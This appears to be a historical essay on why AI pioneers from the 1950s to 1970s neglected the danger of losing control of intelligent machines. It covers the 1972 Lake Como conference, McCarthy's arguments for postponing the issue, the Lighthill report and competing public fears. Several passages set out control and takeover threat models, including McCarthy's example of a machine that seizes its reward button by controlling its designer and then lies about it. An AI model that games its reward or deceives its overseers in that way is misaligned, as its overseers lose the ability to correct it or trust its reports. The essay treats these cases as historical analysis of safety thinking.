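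The disbelief explanation is probably partly right if it means that researchers believed the forecasts only weakly. People can accept a conclusion in argument without changing how they live, and Simon may have predicted machines that could do any job without ever picturing one that refused to do a job it was given. But if "disbelief" covers everyone who failed to act on a forecast, the only evidence for it is the inaction it is supposed to explain, so the explanation can't be tested.

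Some sceptics of the forecasts were also worried about computers. The psychologist Ulric Neisser doubted that anyone would soon program a machine with anything like human motives. Human thinking, he argued, grows with the person, is bound up with emotion and serves many purposes at once, whereas a computer works only on the problem it has been given. He told Burck that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He thought it dangerous to let them make military, economic or moral decisions because they did not think that way. A human official is supposed to do the right thing when something unexpected happens, but a computer can be relied on only in the situations its programmer foresaw.

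In 1973, Firschein and colleagues likewise described machines as "still remote" from human thought, but they studied the effects of less capable machines because computers were becoming more influential. They asked experts which AI products were likely, when they would arrive and whether they were desirable.

McCarthy was sure that intelligent machines would come eventually, and in his 1973 memo he considered whether AI might get "out of hand". He decided that there was little anyone could or should do about it yet, because safeguards would have to rest on a better understanding of intelligence than anyone had.

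## Was the danger treated as a problem for later?

McCarthy had taken much the same view a year earlier, while preparing for a conference on the dangers of intelligent machines. Michie organised the conference, which ten men attended from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como in Italy. Historians hardly noticed the meeting until Powell studied its papers in the foundation's archive and Michie's. These papers are the best evidence for the postponement explanation, although they date from just after the 1950s and 1960s.

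### Who went to Lake Como

Michie spent almost two years arranging the conference. In April 1971 he told the foundation that it would deal with "very startling social repercussions". His title was "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". The threats he had in mind were unemployment, damage to people's view of their own intellect, and military dangers, and he mentioned no benefits.

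By June 1972 the title had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", and the group was to discuss good applications as well as bad ones. Powell considers the change significant because it moved attention from what researchers should do toward what was likely to happen. Researchers can discuss implications by making forecasts, without asking whether their responsibility requires them to change or stop their work.

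The new wording may have an innocent origin. In 1971 Richard Gregory, an experimental psychologist who had helped to found Michie's department at Edinburgh, published "Social implications of intelligent machines", and Michie sent the paper to the foundation to show what the conference would be about. Gregory's view was closer to the original title, since he thought the most important questions might concern "the ethics of responsibility". He also warned that the worst effects of a technology can be ones nobody was looking for. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where residents fell ill. Gregory had left Edinburgh by then and did not go to Italy.

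Five of the ten who did go were academics: Michie; McCarthy and Cordell Green from Stanford; Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London; and John Alan Robinson from Syracuse University. Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject. Michie wanted him as a "lay assessor".

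Three more AI researchers, Seymour Papert, Nils Nilsson and Bernard Meltzer, were invited but could not come. Simon, Newell, Minsky and Good, who had published the bold forecasts, were not there either. William Olson, who ran the villa, wrote that the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie's wife, Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist at Strathclyde University, did attend, and he had insisted that she was a full member of the conference. But Olson counted her among the wives and Green left her out of his outline of the discussion, so her contribution is unknown.

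Michie's reading list was just as narrow. It included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine and two technical papers by McCarthy, Hayes and Green that do not discuss society. He did include a critical article from *Science* by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, who objected to relying on computer scientists to protect everyone else from computers. But he left out Wiener's 1960 article from the same journal, which was still one of the best arguments in print about losing control of machines.

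### What they feared and what they proposed

Wiener's main worry came up anyway. Green's outline lists "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", along with the loss of freedom as people hand decisions over to machines. The group also feared that automatic networks running cities would disregard human values, and that countries would enter "international cut-throat competition" over machine intelligence. Other fears concerned deliberate misuse, whether by political megalomaniacs or by a "democratic tyranny" with better ways to detect, persuade and coerce its citizens.

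To address the loss of control, the group suggested research on programs that could understand other programs. Somebody could have started on this technical problem in 1972 with the small programs of the day. But people would have to be able to trust the program that does the explaining, which is easier if it is much simpler than the program it explains. To hinder megalomaniacs, the group suggested that the state might monitor and control access to large databases. In lectures that November, which he published the following February, Michie also proposed procedures for auditing programs, as well as programs that would teach people how to use intelligent systems.

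None of these measures would have limited AI research itself, and Powell reports that the participants largely refused to consider limits. They also listed benefits, including help for artists and an "overwhelming" contribution to science. They could not decide whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with computers to form "mixed societies".

Several participants doubted that they should be having the discussion yet. Balfour was unsure that the time was right, and Olson noticed similar doubts in the others. At the end they all signed a conclusion, in which they acknowledged that computers and automation were already having "increasingly important social consequences" but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree. The conclusion committed nobody to further work.

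In August 2026 Michie's son Jonathan wrote to *The Guardian* in response to an article about why nobody had listened to warnings about AI. *Why the threat from the rampaging AI machine went ignored* (AInauten News, 2026) reproduces the opening of his letter, in which he pointed out that his father's group had warned of tyranny, coercion and the erosion of human autonomy as early as 1972. He was right, but the group addressed its conclusion to its funders and used it to ask for more time.

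### McCarthy's reasons for waiting

The philosopher Margaret Boden wrote in 2016 that McCarthy refused to join the group because he thought it was too soon to speculate. Powell corrects this, since the conference records list McCarthy as an expert speaker. But Powell also quotes McCarthy as saying that it was "too early to speculate", and cites Boden's book for the quote rather than the archive. The words may be Boden's summary of McCarthy's opinion, or something he said much later.

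The speech that McCarthy planned in April 1972 is a better guide to his views. Its ending helps to explain Boden's mistake, because McCarthy doubted that the conference would be useful and suggested that the participants might waste each other's time. But he did not think it was too early to speculate, and he did so at length. He thought programs could probably become more intelligent than people in every way. He dismissed the science-fiction idea of robots as equal partners, because a machine that matched a person would far surpass people once it ran on the next generation of computer.

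He was less worried about what such a machine would want. He argued that machines would not desire freedom or power unless somebody went to the trouble of programming human motives into them. It would be easier and better, he thought, to have machines tell people how to achieve their own goals within given limits. He was confident that adequate safeguards would let people understand the consequences of a computer's advice before acting on it.

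McCarthy made one exception, for systems that improved themselves without anyone understanding the improvements. He thought these could be dangerous, and hoped that people would instead first understand intelligence and then write programs based on that understanding. In his example, the designer presses a button to reward the machine whenever it does well. The machine's aim is to get him to press the button, and controlling him may be easier than pleasing him. McCarthy's account of how a machine's aims could go wrong is more precise than anything Good published in the 1960s. He then set the problem aside, because existing attempts to build such systems were too primitive to do any harm.

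So he raised a danger, put it off and gave a reason, as the postponement explanation predicts. He thought policy on machines at or above human level could wait until people knew more about them. By the time researchers understood intelligence well enough to build it, he argued, they would also understand the consequences of different policies much better. And once they had an intelligent system, one of the first things to ask it would be how people should use it.

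That argument works only for the method McCarthy preferred. If people have to understand intelligence before they can build it, they will know a good deal about the machine by the time they build it. But in the case he called dangerous, the machine improves itself in ways its makers do not understand, so they could build human-level intelligence knowing little more about its consequences than people did in 1972. Asking the machine for advice would not help much either, because a machine that had learned to control the man with the button would have good reason to lie. Good had made the same mistake in 1965, when he relied on a docile machine to explain how to keep it under control.

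### Was the claim honest?

Powell calls the participants' claim that it was too early "disingenuous". They predicted advances in AI, answered a questionnaire about the future on the first day and again on the last, and described particular risks. According to Powell, they pleaded ignorance only when the discussion turned to action. Powell attributes this to faith that AI would help solve the problems it caused and to fear of losing money, and adds that historians still need to work out how the two motives combined in each participant.

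McCarthy certainly had the faith. He wrote that with AI people would understand the consequences of different policies "much better than we understand them now". But a bad argument can be sincere. He repeated his position in the 1973 memo, and he openly told Michie that the conference might be a waste of time, which is not how people usually behave when they want to seem concerned while doing nothing. A fairer description is that he distinguished between speculating about machines and setting policy for them, and thought only the second was premature. People do this all the time. An engineer can know that a bridge will need a weight limit and still not be able to set one before anyone has chosen the design. (Whether McCarthy was right to wait is a separate matter.)

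The group's joint conclusion is harder to defend. The members could name half a dozen risks and several remedies, so they could at least have recommended a second meeting or a small study.

### The Lighthill report

The threat to funding came from Lighthill's official review of AI, commissioned by Britain's Science Research Council, the main source of money for university research. Lighthill worked at Cambridge, was famous for his work on fluids, and had no background in AI. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) found that the council gave this supposedly independent reviewer a steer in advance, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it quite a strong one. Lighthill would have been hard to win over even without the steer because, Agar argues, he had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems.

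Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers for *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1972), which divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, in which machines replace people at particular jobs such as reading print. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill called it "building robots", by which he meant machines that imitate a range of human abilities without doing any useful job.

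He thought that A and C had produced respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped, and that B was failing. Programs worked when their programmers had built in a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject. Attempts at anything more general ran into the combinatorial explosion. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like a good amateur at an English county club. He concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

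Lighthill also wrote that able and respected scientists were still sending him letters about the prospect of an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and of machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000. He took these letters as a reason to check how earlier predictions had turned out. A British researcher who warned the council about superhuman machines in 1972 would therefore have sounded like the people Lighthill had just used as examples of wild prediction. This supports Powell. Lighthill's list of people he had consulted includes at least four of the ten who went to Lake Como: Michie, McCarthy, Green and Robinson.

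Powell writes that Michie knew, when he set the final agenda, that the report would soon move money away from his research. The dates make this less certain. Lighthill wrote to Michie on 16 February 1972, and five days later Michie complained in a letter that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Michie clearly knew about the review and was worried. But Lighthill dated the report July 1972, the month after the conference, and the written reaction from Michie that Agar cites is from August. Michie may have heard in the spring which way the review was going, since Lighthill was writing to the head of the council by March, but nobody has shown that he did.

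The threat to British funding also cannot explain why the Americans were so cautious. The council did not pay for McCarthy's laboratory, or for research at Xerox and IBM. Powell notes that governments in both countries were cutting back on basic research, which could have worried everyone, but that is a much vaguer pressure than a hostile report. Fear for his funding may well be why Michie added benefits to the agenda, but it is a poor explanation of why McCarthy waited. Powell draws much the same distinction, attributing Michie's caution mainly to circumstances and McCarthy's to his beliefs about AI.

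The council published Lighthill's survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), with comments by Michie and three others. Michie complained for years afterwards that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. McCarthy objected in his review of the survey that Lighthill named many authors but no particular papers. Neither man could risk appearing to agree that AI was going nowhere. AI's promise and its dangers are compatible subjects, because AI can be dangerous only if it works, but a researcher who has to spend his time defending the promise has less time for the dangers.

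### Michie tries again

Michie, at least, did not want to leave the subject for later. In 1973 he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group and some additional experts, admitting that the conference had treated educational and political questions only "superficially". Balfour advised against it because there "seemed rather little support" among the others. Michie then tried in 1974, 1975 and 1976 to hold a second conference, on the Greek island of Spetses, but could not find enough money or participants.

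By then he was looking outside AI, and he invited Michael Hurst, who taught history and politics at Oxford, and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He wrote about the need for "broadening influences", which Olson had said were missing in 1972. He raised the subject again in Leningrad in 1977 and planned an Edinburgh undergraduate course that would cover it. The only preliminary reading he set was the 1973 survey of experts by Firschein and colleagues.

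These failures are in some ways more informative than the conference. People who mean to return to a problem later usually take some small step to ensure it, such as setting a date or giving someone the job. Michie offered to do the work himself, but most of his colleagues were not interested. In practice they dropped the problem, though some of them may have believed they were postponing it.

### Weizenbaum's book

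In 1976 Weizenbaum published a much angrier criticism, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. During the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's own sentences into questions. The geneticist Lederberg (1976) reports in a review that Weizenbaum wrote the book because people had treated ELIZA as a sympathetic companion. Weizenbaum called the leaders of AI the "artificial intelligentsia" and condemned them for not questioning their effect on humanity. Powell shows that historians have oversimplified by often portraying him as the one heretic in an unconcerned field, since Michie had been circulating his own work four years earlier.

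Weizenbaum was less worried about losing control of superhuman machines than about which jobs people should never give to a machine, however well it performed. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no limit in principle to a computer's intelligence, but argued that it would always be alien to some human concerns because a computer could not grow up as a person does. Psychotherapy was one job he would not give to a machine, because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects. He also expected governments to use speech recognition to listen in on telephone calls. Saying that intelligent machines were a long way off would not answer these objections.

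McCarthy had attacked the book in a draft review that linked it to the politics of the New Left, and Weizenbaum compared this to calling someone a "commie". In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) agreed to drop the phrase about the New Left unless he could make it clearer, conceded that he had been wrong to call science the main source of knowledge, and proposed a public debate. He also accused Weizenbaum of helping a movement that wanted the power to approve or forbid scientific research.

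McCarthy's view of computer psychotherapy resembled his 1972 position. He thought work on it was "premature" until people understood mental processes better. But he wanted to postpone building the psychotherapy machine, whereas with human-level AI he wanted only the policy to wait while research went ahead. He did accept that one way of doing that research might be dangerous.

Others in and around the field were more sympathetic to Weizenbaum's book. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, found important concerns in it, obscured by "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations". Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought that even readers who already understood computers could benefit from the challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. But Michie, who might have been an ally, dismissed the book as "demagogy". The book did well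 outside AI. When *Physics Today* chose McCarthy to review it, the physicist Daniel Greenberger complained in *Book-review complaint* (1977) that the magazine was "letting the wolf tend the sheep". The book's tone made it easy to reject, and Sarasin (2022) still finds it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory.

Lederberg's review comes closest of these to the question of control. He expected that people would have to let complicated programs grow beyond what their authors had written in detail. He wrote that people should not trust such a program merely because its designers thought they had been clever, but should treat it as an experiment and judge it by experience. That is sensible advice for any program that people can stop when the experiment goes wrong, but Wiener had worried about machines too fast to stop in time.

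McCarthy and Michie thought Weizenbaum was wrong about science, and they said so at once. They did not say that he had raised a good question too early, so most of this dispute has little to do with postponement.

### Did anyone say "later" in the 1950s and 1960s?

Clear statements that the danger could wait are much harder to find before 1970. The best is Shannon's 1963 remark about machines taking over, but he based it on his doubts about the forecasts, so it supports the disbelief explanation at least as well as this one. Turing, too, mentioned the danger in 1951 and thought it might be centuries away.

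Samuel came closest to McCarthy's argument when he told Burck in 1964 that understanding and control would grow together. But in Samuel's view this left hardly anything to postpone, whereas McCarthy thought people would have to devise safeguards and choose policies when the time came.

In 1968 Clarke attributed the neglect to a lack of time, which suggests that people were too busy to take up the subject. But he was an observer, not a researcher explaining his own choice. Good, by contrast, was calling for a discussion of safeguards by 1970.

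The most important evidence would come from Simon and Minsky, who predicted early dates. Both contributed to *Computers and the World of the Future*, a 1964 book about the effects of computing on society, where they could have discussed the subject. But neither man, in his well-known statements from the period, describes a loss of control and then says that it can wait. Minsky gave the matter half a sentence in 1966 and didn't explain why he said no more.

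Using what researchers said in 1972 to fill this gap would be risky. Of the ten men at Lake Como, only McCarthy had been among the ten official participants at Dartmouth in 1956, and most of the others had joined the field later. The attendees were also willing to spend five days on the field's dangers, so they were probably more concerned than their colleagues, though even they chose to wait.

Waiting was also easier to defend by 1972. Lighthill found that people had entered the field around 1950 or 1960 with high hopes, and that most researchers now admitted to being disappointed. If safeguards would take 15 years to develop, someone who expected the machine in 50 years could put off the work for 35, but someone who expected it in 20 would have to start within five. McCarthy's advice to wait for a better understanding was therefore much less suitable for anyone who accepted Simon's 1960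 forecast.

The evidence from 1972 is a reasonable guide to what Samuel thought in the mid-1960s, because he was already using part of the same argument then. It may also be a guide to what Shannon thought at that time. There is little basis for applying it to the field as a whole or to the 1950s. McCarthy may have reasoned this way in 1960, but the correspondence about the conference begins only in August 1970.

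## What else could explain the silence?

Simon and Minsky are still the hardest to explain. They seem to have believed their predictions that human-level AI would come soon, but neither is known to have decided that the danger could wait. Perhaps they never thought beyond the human level, or had more pressing worries. Or perhaps the field's position was too weak for them to publicize its dangers.

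### Machines that stopped at the human level

Bostrom writes that the pioneers of AI believed human-level machines were close but mostly did not consider machines that went further. He suggests that imagining a machine as intelligent as a person had exhausted their "speculation muscle", so they could not imagine a more intelligent one. He thinks machines will probably pass the human level without slowing down.

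Simon fits this description. In 1960 he forecast machines that could do any human job, and then described workplaces where people and machines still shared the work.

Minsky does not fit this explanation. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints part of an article in which he explained how machines might surpass people. He argued that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not have both. The programs of 1966 were not quite smart enough, because they could only improve programs much simpler than themselves. But once people had written a program that could really improve itself, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin. He expected the arrival of "intellectually superior beings"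 to change human activities and aspirations utterly.

This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, and Minsky was one of the best-known people in the field. He had pictured superintelligence, which Bostrom thinks most of the pioneers could not do. Yet he gave the problem of control only half a sentence in the same passage, so picturing superintelligence was evidently not enough to make him work on controlling it. The same was true, to a lesser extent, of Good, who predicted the explosion in 1959 but still spent most of his 1965 paper on memory and the brain.

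Bostrom's "mostly" leaves room for exceptions. But only four men made the bold forecasts, and two of them, Minsky and Good, are exceptions.

Machines could also be dangerous without passing the human level, as Wiener had argued. Even a machine only as capable as a person could be a threat, because its owners could copy it. A bank that ran a thousand copies of one dishonest clerk would be in trouble even if none was cleverer than an ordinary clerk. Someone who never considered machines beyond the human level therefore still had many reasons to worry.

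The "speculation muscle" describes the gap more than it explains it. One possible cause is researchers' argument with their critics. According to Bostrom, McCarthy later called the early years the "Look, Ma, no hands!" era, when researchers built small programs to refute claims that no machine could ever do some particular thing. The critics chose things that people could do, such as proving a theorem. Building a machine that matched people would have been enough to win that argument, so nobody needed to discuss what the machine would do next. If this explanation is right, researchers only had to defend the possibility of human-level machines in public, and they may have been able to imagine much more.

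Simon and Newell may never have pictured the danger, in which case they could not have doubted it or put off dealing with it. That would do little to explain Minsky's silence after 1966.

### The fear of unemployment

People in the early 1960s worried a good deal about computers, but mostly about dangers other than machines working against their makers. Burck began his 1964 article with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster, both stories about losing control. He then listed three modern fears. Columnists and commentators worried that computers would cause intolerable unemployment. Others feared that very intelligent computers would leave most people in a "humiliating and intolerably inferior role", or that people would let machines make their important decisions for them. His list did not include a machine that worked against its makers, although he briefly considered one later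 in the article.

The best-known statement of the fear about jobs came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. They wrote that revolutions were under way in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. They focused on cybernation, arguing that machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. They expected a growing number of people to be poor despite this abundance, because most people needed a job to buy the goods.

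To support this, the committee pointed out that the official unemployment rate had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official count. A durable machine might cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced. At that price, ignoring running costs, it would pay for itself in four months.

The committee wanted more cybernation, and proposed that the government guarantee everyone an adequate income. It also suggested that the government use its licensing power to regulate the "speed and direction" of cybernation. The committee's aim was to reduce hardship, though a regulator worried about losing control of machines would want much the same power. It warned that Americans wrongly assumed they had the three revolutions under control, meaning that they were not choosing what kind of society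 to have. The machines in the memorandum do exactly what their owners want, and people lose their jobs because the machines work so well.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent the memorandum to President Johnson on 22 March 1964, with copies to the leaders of Congress and the Secretary of Labor, and soon received a reply from the White House. Burck dismissed the committee's members as "offbeat", but senators were interested in the subject too. The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) records a hearing that July, held by an employment subcommittee, on whether to create a national commission on automation and technological progress.

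People close to AI often gave priority to unemployment too. Wiener had warned that automatic machines would do the work of slaves, and that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke" (quoted in Mattick, 1962). In his 1962 essay, Good expected his superhuman machines to cause unemployment by designing efficient robots, and overpopulation by eliminating disease. The next chapter of the same book, by the AI researcher Oliver Selfridge, was about automation. Selfridge thought that being unemployed was harder than most jobs and should pay accordingly. If it paid enough, he wrote, people would willingly give up half their pay to have a job.

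So anyone who wanted to write about computers and society already had a subject with statistics, victims and politicians who would listen, while the problem of machines beyond human control had none of these. This probably helps explain why journalists and officials ignored that problem, and perhaps why Simon did, since his 1960 essay was about management and work.

But worrying about jobs did not stop Wiener and Good from worrying about control. Good went from discussing unemployment to discussing the motives of machines within a page. Attention is limited, but someone who has thought about one effect of intelligent machines is usually better prepared to think about another.

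### The fear of leaving decisions to computers

The worry about decisions was much closer to the problem of control. Johnson and Kobler (1962) raised it in *Science*, in *The Man-Computer Relationship*, two years before Burck reported it. They began with Wiener's 1960 warning about war games and wanted to explain what people would have to do to prove him wrong. The journal that published Wiener's warning had therefore also published a serious answer to it, more sympathetic than Samuel's.

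Johnson and Kobler quoted the president of a trade association who expected machines to make 80 to 90% of executive decisions in American industry before long. They thought people would be most tempted to rely on a computer where they felt least sure of their own judgement, because that was where they would most want a neat answer. They said a computer's output had an "aura of respectability" and came so fast that people might accept it unchecked. In one of their examples, given by Burck, a computer plots the route of a new highway from physical factors alone and ignores whether the road will make a place ugly. As with Wiener's bottle factory, the machine does its task properly, but the task leaves out something people care about.

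They advised keeping people between the machine and anyone its decisions affected, at least until machines could meet stricter requirements. They wrote that the need for caution had much to do with people's ability to judge when and how to use the computer, and little to do with the computer's limited ability. They also wanted research on learning machines to continue.

This was sensible in 1962, but they mainly worried about machines that were not good enough for the jobs people gave them. That made it easy to think that better machines would solve the problem. Burck wrote that the fear of handing over decisions would be "academic" if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, because then their judgements would be superior too.

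That does not follow, because a more intelligent computer with the same instructions would find a cheaper and straighter route for the highway and still ignore the ugliness. Burck came close to Wiener's problem but missed it because of this assumption.

He also answered that competition would keep companies sensible, because a business that gave up responsibility to its computer would be vulnerable to smarter rivals. This is a good reason for companies not to rely on bad machines. But if a machine makes better or faster decisions than people, the same competition will push companies to hand over more decisions to it.

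### The fear of nuclear war

Some people in computing worried most about nuclear war. Edmund Berkeley had worked on computers for the US Navy during the Second World War. He helped found the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and edited the magazine *Computers and Automation*. In *On the Procrustean Bed*, the historian Bernadette Longo (2013) describes his long campaign to make computer scientists take responsibility for how people used their work.

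In 1958 Berkeley published a parable about a locksmith. A stranger offers to pay him well to open a safe if he wears a blindfold on the way there and does not ask whose safe it is. The job takes him several years. Later he reads in the newspaper that the safe contained "a supremely intelligent directing mechanism" for flying weapons. The newspaper also reports that the stranger can use it to destroy any person or city and is now giving orders to the whole world.

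Berkeley had imagined a supremely intelligent machine, but one that obeys its owner perfectly. The owner is the danger, and the locksmith is to blame for not asking questions. Berkeley was thinking of the scientists who designed guidance systems for missiles with hydrogen bombs. He had good reason to worry about them, but his worry was not about the machine's own aims.

That year the ACM set up a small committee on the social responsibilities of computer people, with Berkeley as a member. In its report, finished in November, the committee said that computer people could not rightly ignore or delegate their responsibilities. To illustrate an undesirable use of computers, it quoted the head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who feared that a radar set, a telephone circuit and a computer would decide to destroy an enemy nation, and that anyone who asked to check the calculations would already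 be too late.

This was Wiener's argument about speed, a year before he gave his lecture in Chicago. The committee treated it as a point about missiles. It could also have asked how people should supervise any machine that acts faster than they can follow, a technical question that would have suited the society's many technical members. Its examples of good uses for computers were research on cancer and mental illness, solving city traffic problems and translating scientific work.

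The ACM's council said in December that it had not had time to study the report. Computers and Automation (1959) announced that the council had accepted the report on 4 March, voted down a motion to disband the committee, and would keep the committee "on a stand-by basis". A session was planned for the annual meeting in September. A large computer conference held in the same city and the same week as the council's March decision included F. B. Wood's paper *The social responsibility of engineers and scientists* (1959). So people in computing were publicly discussing their responsibilities before the 1960s, though the committee's discussion was mostly about weapons, jobs and loyalty to one's country.

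Berkeley was still campaigning in August 1972, when the ACM invited him to speak at its 25th anniversary dinner. He predicted that humanity would be extinct within 500 years, and blamed nuclear weapons and irreversible changes to the environment, such as the rising level of carbon dioxide. He called for an "association for the Prevention of Doomsday". Two years earlier, Good had proposed an association to deal with ultraintelligent machines, but in Longo's account of the speech, Berkeley did not list machines among the causes of doomsday.

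The threat of nuclear war was a reason to do somewhat less work on a danger twenty years away, but not to ignore it. Suppose someone in 1960 thought there was a 2% chance each year of a war that would end civilisation. The chance of reaching 1980 without one would be 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%, so work on a danger expected in 1980 would lose about a third of its value. The fear of war probably mattered more by influencing which problems people found urgent and how they spent their time.

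People who thought that unemployment had already arrived and that nuclear war might come any day would naturally leave intelligent machines for later, even if they expected such machines to come. This explains the silence of people like Berkeley, who spent years on the dangers of technology, better than it explains the silence of researchers who wrote about no dangers at all.

### A field on the defensive

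Paul Armer of RAND described AI's public standing in "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines", which he revised in 1962. He wanted to improve the climate for research. Many people were hostile to the idea of a thinking machine, and computer makers were quick to deny that their products thought. He also cited the race with the Soviet Union as a reason to support the work.

Computer makers had an obvious commercial reason for their denials, since nervous customers would be reassured to hear that a computer did only what people told it to do. But a company that said this could hardly then fund research into what to do if a machine did something else.

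Researchers also disliked the fuss. In a footnote, Burck reports that many of them shuddered at the name "artificial intelligence" because it aroused "irrelevant emotional responses" in people who thought it sacrilegious to imitate the brain. Turing had likewise counted the fear of being overtaken among the irrational reasons for disliking thinking machines. Supporters of AI mostly heard this fear from people who did not want the research to succeed or did not believe it could. Supporters could easily have treated every worry about thinking machines as another prejudice, including the well-argued ones.

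The association with science fiction could also help explain the silence. In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, the mathematician Marcia Ascher (1962) quoted a local newspaper's question about who but a science fiction writer would venture to predict the future of computers. She thought the greatest value of such stories was their concern for the social and moral effects of technology, but her praise for the writers did not help scientists who shared that concern.

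Armer's appeal to Soviet competition had a different effect. It could make any call for caution sound like a proposal to let the Soviet Union win. But a country would only need to race for powerful machines, and the more powerful a machine is, the more it matters whether people can control it. Armer's argument for supporting AI was therefore also a reason to study its dangers, though people who want to win a race seldom use it that way.

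If researchers kept quiet to protect the field, they should have been more worried in private than in print. Michie's 1972 poll fits this fairly well, since far more people told him that the risk of a takeover was serious than had ever written about it. But there would have been a similar gap even if no one was hiding anything, because writing an article takes much more effort than answering a poll. And Michie ran the poll when British funding was under threat, which may have made researchers more careful than they had been ten years earlier.

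Concern for the field's reputation is another explanation that fits Simon and Minsky poorly. Simon would not have told a banquet in 1957 that machines could now think, learn and create if he had been afraid of sounding like a novelist. Both men kept making forecasts even though these annoyed critics and embarrassed colleagues. Concern for reputation better explains why less famous researchers said nothing and why people at IBM were so reassuring.

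### Military money

Much of the money for AI came from the armed forces. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field that Minsky submitted in October 1960, acknowledges support from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. Researchers with military funding had a reason not to criticise how their sponsors used computers.

Longo found that this affected the ACM's discussions. Saul Gorn, who chaired the 1958 committee, warned its members that a large part of the ACM's membership did government work and that questions of patriotism would arise. Gorn himself thought the ACM's purpose was purely scientific. He wrote that scientists should find out what computers could do, whether other people used them for good or ill. Another member, Arvid Jacobson, thought computing was so closely tied to the country's defence that the ACM had to be a national organisation before it could become international.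 Berkeley had admitted in 1955 that he no longer spoke as freely as he used to, because of Senator Joseph McCarthy and others who promoted "guilt by association". At the 1972 dinner, several prominent members walked out while Berkeley was condemning companies that made weapons for the war in Vietnam.

Military funding explains a good deal of the silence about weapons, but much less of the silence about control. A military sponsor has little reason to pay for criticism of missiles, but it should want to know whether a machine will follow orders or choose its own targets. Researchers could have presented work on control as a way to make military computers more reliable, and the sponsors might well have paid for it. Military funding also did not stop Minsky from publishing his 1966 remarks about intellectually superior beings, and his sponsors would have had little reason to object if he had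 added a paragraph on how to control them.

Gorn's division of labour may have mattered more than the money. If scientists are responsible only for finding out what machines can do, and users are responsible for what they do with them, nobody has the job of asking whether a machine will do what its users want. The users do not understand the machine well enough to ask, and the scientists think the question is someone else's responsibility.

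### How people judged new technology

The period's low standards for assessing new technology, which Bostrom mentions, may also have played a part. The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on the effects of new inventions, only in 1972. In the 1950s and 1960s, no routine procedure required AI researchers to ask what might go wrong if they succeeded.

Some scientists did ask such questions without one. When Berkeley proposed the ACM committee, he took the atomic scientists as his model, because they had accepted a special responsibility for their work and published the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to discuss it. But they founded the *Bulletin* after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what their work could do. Computer scientists had no comparable disaster to learn from. The Triple Revolution committee was also responding to a harm it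 believed had already begun, unemployment caused by machines.

Weak standards explain why no institution made AI researchers think about safety, but not why so few did so unprompted. Wiener and Good did, and they worked under the same standards as everyone else.

The usual practice was to build a technology first and deal with its effects when they appeared. Researchers who followed it would have put safety off without deciding to. That would help explain why researchers before 1970 so rarely said that the danger could wait, since people seldom announce that they are doing what everyone else does. This explanation is hard to test, because a researcher who postponed the problem by habit would have left the same record as one who had never thought of it.

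## Would safety research have been useful so early?

Waiting until a technology's effects appear is safe only if there will still be time to deal with them. If superintelligent machines arrive in year A and the safety work takes L years, researchers must start by year A − L to finish in time.

If L is 15 years, Good's 1959 range of 1972 to 1989 puts the latest start date between 1957 and 1974. The first of those years was already over when Good gave his lecture, so someone who accepted his dates had little reason to wait. But the 15 years is only an illustration, because nobody in 1960 knew how long the work would take, and other values of L change the answer a good deal.

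| Forecast | Machine expected | Latest start if L is 5 years | If L is 15 years | If L is 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | 1972 to 1989 | 1967 to 1984 | 1957 to 1974 | 1942 to 1959 |
| Simon, 1960 | 1980 | 1975 | 1965 | 1950 |
| Minsky, 1964 | About 1994 | 1989 | 1979 | 1964 |
| Median answer in Michie's poll, 1972 | About 2022 | 2017 | 2007 | 1992 |

The typical respondent to Michie's poll could reasonably have left safety research to the next generation. Simon could have waited until 1975, but only if he had reason to think five years would be enough for the research.

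Uncertainty about the date was not a good reason to wait either. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people can plan for AI without first being certain when it will arrive. Suppose the machine was equally likely to arrive in any of the 18 years from 1972 to 1989, and the safety research took 15 years. Researchers who began at the start of 1960 would have had a 17% chance of finishing too late (3 years out of 18). Starting in 1965 would have raised that chance to 44%, and starting in 1970 to 72%.

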